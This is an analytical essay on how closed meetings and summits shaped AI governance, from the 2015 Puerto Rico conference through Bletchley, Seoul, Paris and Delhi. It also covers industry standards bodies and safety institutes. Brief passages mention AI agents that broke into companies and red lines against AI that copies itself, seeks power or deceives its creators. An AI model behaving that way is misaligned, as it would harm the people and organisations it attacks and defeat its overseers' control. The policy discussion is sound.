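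Standards can also break the law by shutting out a competitor. In 1980 a private fire-safety association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Companies that made or sold steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the leading steel pipe company was not immune from the claim. A small AI company could bring a similar case if the six signatories wrote a standard that only they could meet and used it to keep others out of the market.

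Trump's signature doesn't remove this risk. Even if the Justice Department decides not to sue, state governments and injured competitors still can. A 2004 law gives some protection to organisations that write standards, provided that their procedures are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part in these organisations, but it gives them a practical reason to let other people in, apart from any argument about democracy.

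### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the signatories were already planning the standards authority that Austin criticised. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. The plan copied the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator. That month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

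The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahwithout the government. By late September they had considered several well-known people for chief executive of the new body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

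Besides setting standards, the authority would certify outside auditors. This could fix a weakness in the accord, which let a company hire the most lenient auditor it could find. But the companies being audited would run the body that certifies the auditors. Nobody had said by then what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. If it could do nothing, a strict standard would mainly bind the companies that wanted to follow it anyway.

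Federal oversight would also have helped the AI companies with antitrust. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange could fix brokers' commissions without breaking the antitrust laws, because Congress had put a federal agency in charge of supervising those commissions. Even if the AI companies copy FINRA's structure, they can't use that defence unless Congress gives them a supervisor. The lack of an overseer, which Austin complains about, is therefore a problem for the companies as well as for the public.

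Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, and wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate". Gomez has a stake in the matter, because Cohere competes with these companies and would suffer if they wrote standards to suit themselves, but the complaint still describes the problem well. Meta and Nvidia may have a similar worry about the authority, because the three companies behind it include those that most want a slowdown. Under the accord, all six companies are supposed to write standards together, so two private groups with different members could soon be doing the same job.

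### Meetings without a text to examine

Other meetings between leaders and executives are harder to assess than the one that produced the accord. A photograph published by the Council on Foreign Relations shows Trump, Altman and Hassabis at a working lunch with G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026. Hassabis proposed the standards body the following month. He may have tested the idea on the leaders at the lunch, or the lunch and the proposal may be unrelated.

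An outsider would need a text agreed at the meeting, and some idea of who drafted it, to find out who influenced whom at Evian or at the September 2026 roundtable at Dumfries House in Scotland. The photograph shows that two companies had access to several governments at once, but not that any government changed its plans as a result.

### Were voluntary terms the only ones available?

Supporters of both White House agreements can argue that a promise was better than the realistic alternative, which was no promise at all. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg made a related point outside the White House when he described the accord as something "the whole industry could come to", and a stricter text might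 have had fewer signatories.

The argument is fairly good for July 2023. Congress was not close to passing a general law on AI, and Senator Schumer had only just announced the forums that were supposed to prepare one. Voluntary terms were the quickest option available to Biden, but not the only one, since the executive order that followed about three months later made some reporting compulsory.

In 2026 a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had the deadline, government tester and penalty that the accord lacked. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the lunch. It would make developers put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, and would fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. On the day the bill was introduced,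 California enacted a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

A bill's existence doesn't show that it could pass. Most bills never get a vote, and a contested one usually needs 60 of the 100 senators. Congress had not enacted the White House's own *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by July either. If "available" means that Congress would have passed binding rules that autumn, the defenders are very probably right.

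But some of the people at the lunch had a lot of influence over which options were available. Johnson, as Speaker, largely decides which bills the House votes on, and Trump could have asked Republicans to support one. Trump had promised that same day never to "stifle" the technology. When people who could change the options say there is only one, they are partly describing their own preference.

The president could also have acted without Congress. Three of the leading companies had wanted federal oversight of their standards body, and a draft executive order existed. That order failed inside the administration, and the companies disagreed among themselves, so the industry as a whole did not talk a willing government out of regulation. The text that was presented came from one of the companies that wanted less oversight.

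Even a voluntary text could have set a date for the first audit, or required each company to publish a summary of the auditor's findings, without a vote in Congress. Zuckerberg and Huang might have refused to sign a firmer text, but the milder one didn't bring in the whole industry either, since Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch and left without signing.

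## Did the meetings change what governments worked on?

Defenders and critics of closed meetings both assume that the meetings matter. A third view is that they are mostly ceremony. On this view, cabinets, company boards and the news set the agenda, and a summit gives leaders a date and a setting for announcing decisions they have already made.

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies the AI safety community, takes roughly this view of the Bletchley Park summit. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that countries want to join such a summit "even though nothing substantive happens there". Ahmed saw the summit as marketing by governments that expect to set the global pace because the companies and researchers are in their countries. If this is right, the trade unions lost little by being left out in 2023,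 and the speed and candour that defenders of closed meetings praise made little difference to policy.

The view that AI summits are ceremonial is hard to test, because the governments that attend them are already interested in AI. A minister who attends a summit in November and opens an institute in February may be doing both because voters are worried about chatbots.

### Three tests for influence

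A claim that a meeting influenced a government is convincing if it passes three tests:

1. The item was absent before the meeting, or nobody with power was acting on it.
2. Something from the meeting reappears afterwards, such as its wording, its participants or money that somebody promised there.
3. No other cause explains the change equally well.

Suppose a transport minister announces a new railway at a conference. If the last budget had already paid for the line, the conference was only a stage for the announcement. If the government had planned the line for 2035 and the conference led ministers to bring it forward to 2030, the conference was an accelerant. If nobody with power had been considering a railway until the minister met an engineer at the conference, the conference was a cause.

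The tests can miss real influence. An official may change her mind at a meeting and never mention it, and under the Chatham House Rule, the other participants may not name her. A claim that fails the tests is therefore unproven but may still be true.

The kind of change someone claims also matters. A government can endorse a text without spending money, changing a law or making a company behave differently.

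### The Puerto Rico conference of 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, two years before its Asilomar conference. The Puerto Rico meeting was the more closed of the two. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says that the organisers kept the media out and applied the Chatham House Rule to encourage candid discussion. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that they did not make the event public until it was over.

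FLI names about 80 people in the group photograph, including Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and the three founders of DeepMind. They discussed the economic effects of AI, the law, how soon AI might match people, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Afterwards FLI published an open letter calling for robust and beneficial AI, with a list of research priorities. Belfield reports that more than 8,000 people had signed the letter by 2020. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research.

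Musk was already worried about AI before the conference, and had publicly compared building it to "summoning the demon" a few months earlier. But he said he made the gift because of the researchers' support. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in a news report that the Oxford Martin School reproduced as *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Donors don't always give their real reasons, and Musk might have funded something similar later. Still, the researchers' support seems the best explanation for why this money went to this organisation in that month.

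FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. It had planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money in this round. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than FLI could afford. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the total at about $7 million, while FLI's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives $6.5 million. The teams studied questions such as how AI systems could learn what people want, how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, and how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control".

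Open Philanthropy believed this was the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. It thought some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, but it was "far from clear" that most would have. This estimate is fairly candid for a funder with a stake in the programme, although FLI's staff reviewed it before publication. Open Philanthropy also regretted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Deep learning underlies today's frontier models, so the programme enlarged the field without concentrating on what governments would later worry about.

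The case for an effect on governments is much weaker. Belfield argues that activism in 2015 shaped the terms of the debate, which countries then turned into national principles and strategies. He worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had helped support the conference, and in his paper he doesn't trace any particular strategy back to San Juan.

At least one person who attended the conference later took a government post. Paul Christiano, who is in the group photograph and led one of the funded projects, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. But by then he had worked at OpenAI and founded a research organisation that tested frontier models, and either would explain the appointment better than his attendance at a conference nine years earlier.

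### What became of the Asilomar principles

Belfield counts more than a dozen sets of AI principles that other groups published after FLI released its own in 2017. The timing suggests that FLI influenced them, but the idea wasn't new, since FLI had compiled its list partly from earlier reports by other organisations. Google had a more immediate reason to publish principles in June 2018, because its employees had just protested over Project Maven.

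Francesca Rossi and Jaan Tallinn, who both helped make the Asilomar conference happen, later sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. But they were only two of its 52 members, and the Commission had its own reasons for wanting guidelines. FLI probably helped make lists of principles fashionable, but many would very likely have been written without it.

The clearest official use of the principles was in California, where the state legislature passed a resolution in 2018 supporting all 23. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) records that the resolution had more than 60 co-authors in the Assembly and that nobody in either chamber voted against it. In June 2023 another member introduced a nearly identical resolution. Both resolutions took their wording from FLI's text.

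But these were endorsements of principles that, according to the committee's analysis, are not legally binding. No organisation had registered support for the 2023 version or opposition to it. The same analysis lists four AI bills from that year that would have had practical effects, such as requiring an inventory of the state's high-risk automated systems or creating an office to oversee them. By July, committees had held back two of the four, and a third had been postponed by its author. Legislators seem to have been much more willing to agree with the principles than to pass rules.

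FLI used the principles in a March 2023 open letter that asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted the Importance principle, which says that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and complained that nobody was doing so. This is weak evidence of influence, because FLI was quoting a text it had drafted. The 2017 guests had also voted only for care and resources. That wording was general enough to win 90% support, and six years later FLI could use it to lend authority to a pause that many of the same guests might have rejected.

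The leading laboratories did not pause, but in April 2023 members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter by asking President Biden and the president of the European Commission to call a global summit on AI. The letter therefore probably did more than the principles to put AI risk on the agenda that year.

### What was under way before Bletchley

By the time the guests reached Bletchley Park, governments and companies had been busy for months.

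| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | FLI publishes the pause letter |
| April 2023 | The UK announces a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| June 2023 | Rishi Sunak announces the summit |
| July 2023 | The White House announces the companies' voluntary commitments and says an executive order is coming |
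| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a policy that ties its safety measures to what its models can do |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order |
| 1 November 2023 | The summit opens |

The release of ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation for everything below it in the table. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed called the release "the main thing that happened" to make policymakers think about AI risk. The public could suddenly see what a language model could do, and people who had been sceptical of the danger became worried.

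ChatGPT opened what Kingdon calls a policy window. This explains why governments paid attention to AI, but not what they chose to do. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month, while Britain built a team to test frontier models. Other countries could have focused on copyright or job losses.

National security explains more of what governments chose to work on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) attributes the new rules on frontier models to governments' "profound national security concerns", especially that AI might help people make cyber-weapons or biological weapons. A government with those fears would naturally want to test models for those abilities. But some of the people who briefed officials on the dangers also went to the closed meetings, so the meetings and the alarm about security may have a common source.

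### Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) tried to describe that source in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They treat people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Several overlapping movements contributed to this community, including longtermism and effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

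The project began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded before his exchange collapsed. Ahmed had known people in these circles as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to see what a lot of new money would do. The researchers analysed the community's web forums and careers advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers, and its prize competitions.

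Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities support one another. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, get career advice, join an AI company and spend evenings reading safety research on a forum. Other members go to universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this dispersal gives the community continuing influence over how the world discusses AI. On this account, the influence doesn't depend on any single summit, because members already work in many of the places that advise governments.

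Ahmed told Overthink that the community wasn't very big in 2022 but had a lot of money. She told Hendrix that some professors took grants to buy time away from teaching without looking into the funders' beliefs. Ahmed also objected that members post research on forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's posts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives this complaint a little support. None of the ten AI alignment papers in the pilot study cited an independent check of its main claim, but the sample is very small and Navaie coded the papers alone.

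Ahmed and colleagues explain how the community sustains itself better than they show what it changed. They examined what members wrote and funded, but didn't trace an idea from a forum into a particular law. They also chose not to study rival communities in depth, such as people who work on discrimination by existing systems, so it is hard to tell whether AI safety was unusual in having forums, funders and fellowships. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. These reviewers shared a critical view of the industry, so they may have been less likely to challenge the paper's assumptions.

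Even so, its account fits surprisingly well with the one Belfield gave in 2020 from inside the community. Belfield drew on earlier research to argue that groups of experts persuade governments most easily when an issue is new and uncertain, policy is at an early stage, and the experts have access to decision-makers and are more united than their rivals. He thought this opportunity was already shrinking because the sense of novelty was fading, but ChatGPT later restored that novelty.

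The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a rough test of how much the money mattered. The community lost one of its largest funders in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its influence on governments still grew. This suggests that a group that had long been preparing benefited from an event it hadn't planned. But FTX's failure doesn't show that the money was unimportant, because other wealthy donors, including Open Philanthropy, were still paying for the work.

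### The safety institutes

The British institute grew out of the taskforce the government announced in April 2023. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe how the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. Sunak announced the institute six days before the summit at Bletchley Park opened, so the discussions there did not lead to its creation. The approaching summit may have given him a reason to make a temporary team permanent, but the money and many of the plans were already in place.

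The evidence that the Bletchley summit changed what governments worked on is stronger abroad than in Britain. Araujo and colleagues conclude that the American and Japanese AI safety institutes, like the British one, were "heavily influenced by the process in the UK that culminated with the Bletchley summit". The United States announced its institute at the summit, and Japan set one up in February 2024. All three concentrated on testing advanced models, and none could regulate companies.

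The United States and Japan also had their own reasons to set up institutes. In an executive order, Biden had already told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing models. Japan had led the G7's work on AI in 2023. Both countries seem to have copied the form of Britain's institute, a small technical body inside government, but neither matched its budget. The American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024, while the British one had around £100 million and dozens of researchers.

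Ciaran Martin, the former cybersecurity official who attended the Bletchley Park summit, made a related claim about the executive order in his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government. He thought the summit had acted as a "forcing function" on the United States, since officials work to deadlines. Reporters had instead written that Washington upstaged the summit by publishing the order two days earlier. Martin's claim is plausible for the order's date but can't explain its existence, because the White House had said in July that it was writing an order.

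Deadlines may also explain why several countries announced institutes at Bletchley Park and the summit that followed, though governments also like to save finished plans for public events. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation applies.

Both leaders who created the institutes left office within 15 months, but the institutes have survived, which a merely ceremonial project normally would not. In Britain the new Labour government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias, which Matt Clifford had counted as a safety subject in 2023. In October 2026 ministers promised it another £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the promise to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, which explain the extra money much better than a summit three years earlier. The institute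 is still not a regulator, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

The American institute changed more. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by autumn 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still works on tests. In October the data company Scale published a benchmark for chemical risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's staff had begun answering informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

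The Bletchley Park summit had little influence on recent American testing policy. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration still hadn't published the framework.

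### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the strongest candidate for an effect of the Bletchley Park summit. Ministers agreed there to commission it, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, became its chair. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The link to the summit is unusually easy to trace because the countries that attended nominated many of the report's advisers.

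Before the summit, several people had proposed an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, and the president of the European Commission had called for something like it in September 2023. The United Nations later set up its own scientific panel on AI. Without the summit, there would probably have been some international review of the science by now, but it would have come later and in a different form.

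It is much less clear what the report has changed inside governments. Belfield (2024) expected it to inform the work of the institutes and later summits. Officials may well use it, but they could cite it in a briefing without changing any policy because of it. The best evidence of influence would be a ministry that altered a plan and gave one of the report's findings as the reason.

### The Seoul commitments and the laws that followed

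At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework would set out which risks the company would treat as intolerable, how it would measure them, and what it would do as a model approached the limit. The company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below the limit.

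Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul summit began, so these three were promising something they had already done. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published nothing comparable until February 2025, shortly before or around the deadline. The timing is good evidence that the Seoul commitments affected them. They might have published eventually anyway, since their competitors had, but all three are unlikely to have picked that month by chance.

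Several other signatories missed the deadline without penalty. Publishing a framework also doesn't prove that a company has changed how it builds models. Proving that would require a case in which a company delayed a release or added a safeguard only because its framework required it.

Legislators have since made some of these promises compulsory. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. In the EU, a code of practice under the AI Act calls for developers of the most powerful models to write a framework and give it to the regulator.

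The similarities between the frameworks at Bletchley Park, at Seoul and in these laws don't show that the summits led to the laws, because some of the legislative work began before either summit. The EU had been working on its Act since 2021, and Scott Wiener, the California senator behind the state's law, outlined a bill on frontier models in September 2023. In February 2024 Wiener introduced a fuller version that would have made developers write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice, which helped to shape the narrower law of 2025.

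The Seoul commitments may still have made the laws easier to pass. Once most of the large companies had published frameworks, they could less easily argue that writing one was impossible or ruinous. The drawback is that the commitments gave legislators a convenient model that the companies had designed.

### Cause, accelerant or stage

The Bletchley Park meeting helped bring about the scientific report, but its role in the British institute was largely ceremonial. In general, the meetings had the clearest effects where someone present could provide money, commission work or set a deadline without waiting for a legislature.

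| Result | Best rival explanation | Most likely role of the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research grants of 2015 | Musk was already worried about AI | Puerto Rico was a cause |
| Later sets of AI principles | Earlier proposals, and protests inside companies | Asilomar was at most an accelerant |
| California's resolution of 2018 | None for the wording | Asilomar was a cause, but of an endorsement with no known effect on law or company conduct |
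| Pause letter of 2023 | The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Asilomar supplied a quotation |
| UK institute | The taskforce of April 2023 | Bletchley was mainly a stage |
| US and Japanese institutes | Biden's executive order, Japan's G7 work and alarm after ChatGPT | Bletchley was an accelerant |
| International AI Safety Report | Existing proposals for a scientific panel | Bletchley was a cause of this report and an accelerant for the idea |
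| Company safety frameworks | Policies that leading companies had already written | Seoul was a stage for three companies and an accelerant for several others |
| Laws requiring frameworks | Company practice, and bills that predated the summits | Seoul was at most a weak accelerant |

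## What closing or opening the room changes

Defenders of closed meetings think that people who can't agree in public can sometimes agree in private. Organisers have an interest in saying so, and nobody has tested the claim by holding the same AI meeting both open and closed. The best independent evidence comes from central banking and trade disputes, where researchers can compare how people behaved under different rules on openness.

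### What people say when outsiders can read it

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has taped its meetings since the 1970s, and for years its members believed that staff erased the tapes. In October 1993 they learned that staff had kept transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had told Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

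*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare the transcripts from before and after the change. Greenspan was partly right. Afterwards, members interacted less, stuck more closely to a script and cited more figures.

The economy was changing in the same years, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members, who still had a reputation to make, with experienced ones, and found that the newer members changed more. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, the newer members used more numbers and covered more topics. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. So publicity seems to have made them better prepared but less willing to disagree.

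To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured whose topics the other members took up. The newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain in preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of dissent. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) supports this with an index of disagreement in what members say rather than how they vote. The index had no relation to risks to economic growth in data ending before 1994, but it did in 15-year periods ending between 2005 and 2013. (In one version of the index, the relation broke down once the data included the pandemic.)

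Publicity can also lead committee members to settle embarrassing disputes before they meet, as Calomiris (2020) argues has happened at the Federal Reserve. Its governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 and only four in the next 20 years. However, the presidents of the regional reserve banks sit on the same committee, and their dissents fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Publicity alone therefore can't explain why the governors almost stopped dissenting.

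This evidence gives some support for closed meetings on AI, especially for junior people. If a five-year delay was not enough to make new committee members comfortable with dissent, an engineer is unlikely to criticise her employer's safety test on a live webcast. But the same evidence suggests that closed meetings allow people to turn up less prepared, a drawback that organisers rarely mention. The evidence also comes from a committee whose members had to attend, while people invited to an AI summit can decline.

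### Who gains from a private deal

Central bankers mostly want the same thing, but negotiators often want different things, so meeting in private may affect both whether they reach an agreement and who benefits from it.

In World Trade Organization disputes, governments first try to settle in private. If one country complains that another's customs rules keep out its steel, the second country can agree in private talks to let in more of the first one's steel without doing the same for other exporters. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* found that in the disputes from 1995 to 2011, complaining countries' trade gained disproportionately more than that of other members after early private settlements. This advantage disappeared where a ruling had made the facts public.

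The gap was also much smaller when other governments joined a dispute as third parties, though critics say third parties make settlement less likely. Disputes that end early may differ from the rest in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

*Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment in which people bargained through public or private messages. When participants were competing with each other, they used the private channel to seek favours from whoever had power. Outcomes were more equal when all messages were public.

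Publicity can also harm negotiations. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, a theoretical paper, considers negotiators who represent others, as diplomats do. If the people they represent can watch, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look competent. In a televised meeting, a minister may likewise reject wording that she would have accepted in private.

Closing a meeting probably makes agreement easier, but those outside may get a worse deal. Those outside the September 2026 White House meeting included smaller AI companies and the public.

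### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Since October 2023, scientists from China and the West have met privately to discuss AI. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two scientists at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which had met five times by spring 2026. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, began as a project of the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI and later became independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Each meeting is by invitation and ends with a public statement.

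The statements have become more specific. In 2023 the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records. At the second meeting, in March 2024, participants called for red lines in AI development, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). They wanted to prohibit systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators.

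The participants in Venice that September spent three days discussing how to enforce those lines, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes. They proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross the lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces another idea, to let companies sell in a market only if they met global standards. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI that does not do what people intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

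The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by the institute that Zhang founded, includes the statement in English. The signatories predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay release, and to put these in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". No company or government agreed to anything that firm at Bletchley Park or the White House.

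*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compares an earlier statement by scientists with the Bletchley Declaration. The scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", while the governments at Bletchley wrote of "unintended issues of control".

The scientists could not commit their governments to anything, which made it much easier for them to agree on stronger wording, whether or not they met in private. Several of them had also already expressed these views in public. Bengio, Russell and Zhang had all signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, five months before the first dialogue. Privacy may have helped the participants work out details or explain what their governments would accept, but they clearly did not need it to say that AI was dangerous.

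The effect on governments is uncertain too. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) credits the dialogues with advancing cooperation between the two countries, alongside official talks and an agreement that AI should not control decisions on nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the United States and China proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Five months earlier, the scientists in London had asked for arrangements to share information about AI-enabled attacks. The timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced the proposal, but AI agents had broken into companies that summer, and officials could probably see without the scientists' advice that an alert system might be useful.

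### The FAR.AI working group

The working group on self-improving AI that Conitzer joined in October 2026 is a small example of what an organiser can and can't do by choosing the question. Its leader, who did not work for FAR.AI, wanted the conditions for going ahead to be specific and achievable.

This request assumes that some achievable set of conditions would be enough, so a person who thinks nobody should build such AI has nothing to put on the list. The member who withdrew objected to the framing for roughly this reason. The rest agreed to continue after assurances that nobody had rigged the process to reach a particular result.

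The objector's decision is understandable, but it would have made the group's output misleading. Anyone who read the finished list without Conitzer's account would see only conditions from people willing to suggest some, and wouldn't know that one person thought no reasonable list existed. The form of the question was enough to exclude that view without the organiser having to suppress it.

But the leader did not get a short, practical list either. Everyone in the group was sceptical, and the conditions they proposed varied widely in difficulty. Governments can start reducing security flaws now, but a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity may be decades away, or impossible. The group expected that several conditions would be necessary at once, and if that understanding is one of them, the conditions cannot all be met yet and may never be.

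The members also reopened the question and had to discuss whether it still counts as self-improvement if people supply the hardware or approve each step. Conitzer's condition was that people should first learn to think clearly about what such AI might do, which amounts to an objection to listing conditions so early.

An organiser can therefore rule out an answer by how they word the question, but they can't easily get their preferred answer from sceptical guests. They would have more control if they also wrote the summary, or kept only the conditions that nearly everyone supported. Conitzer is one participant describing one group, and he doesn't suggest anybody acted in bad faith.

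### The Paris and Delhi summits

The governments that hosted the later AI summits invited far more people than Britain had.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | About 150 | More than 1,000, from over 100 countries | Hundreds of thousands of visitors, including those at a public exhibition |
| Topics | Safety of frontier AI | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Seven themes, including skills, inclusion, trusted AI and economic growth |
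| Declaration | Mainly the risks of frontier AI | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI | Wider access to AI and its benefits, through voluntary measures |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | About 60, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | More than 80, including the United States and China |

The Paris summit included much of what the critics of Bletchley had wanted. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) describes how France set up open working groups beforehand and added a track on the future of work. The declaration's signatories supported AI that improves working life and opposed market concentration, an issue Amba Kak had been almost alone in raising at Bletchley.

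Civil society groups were divided over the result. Those concerned with work and market power saw their issues included in the text, though without binding rules. Those most worried about catastrophe, including the Future of Life Institute, considered Paris a step backwards because it gave so little attention to the dangers of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and shares that worry, called it a missed opportunity.

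The United States and Britain refused to sign. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. In his Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

Large meetings can keep the most important governments together, even though Paris did not. Delhi was much larger, and both the United States and China endorsed its declaration. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of US president doesn't explain the difference. The wording is a better explanation than the size, since a voluntary text about spreading the benefits of AI contains very little that a government would refuse. Campaigners also had very little to enforce, and groups such as AI Now that had asked for binding law after the Senate forums still did not have it.

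The hosts also wanted different things. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on safety, President Macron used the Paris summit to attract investment, and India wanted developing countries to have more access to AI. Velasco and colleagues note that each summit largely followed the host's national priorities. Macron would probably still have talked about investment if he had invited only 150 people.

Frontier safety was still discussed at Delhi, but in a session rather than across the whole summit. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a panel at which Singapore's Josephine Teo, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control, called for an update of an expert text on safety research. The update came out in July as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Since Teo's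 own government was behind the update, the summit probably gave her a place to promote the plan rather than prompting it.

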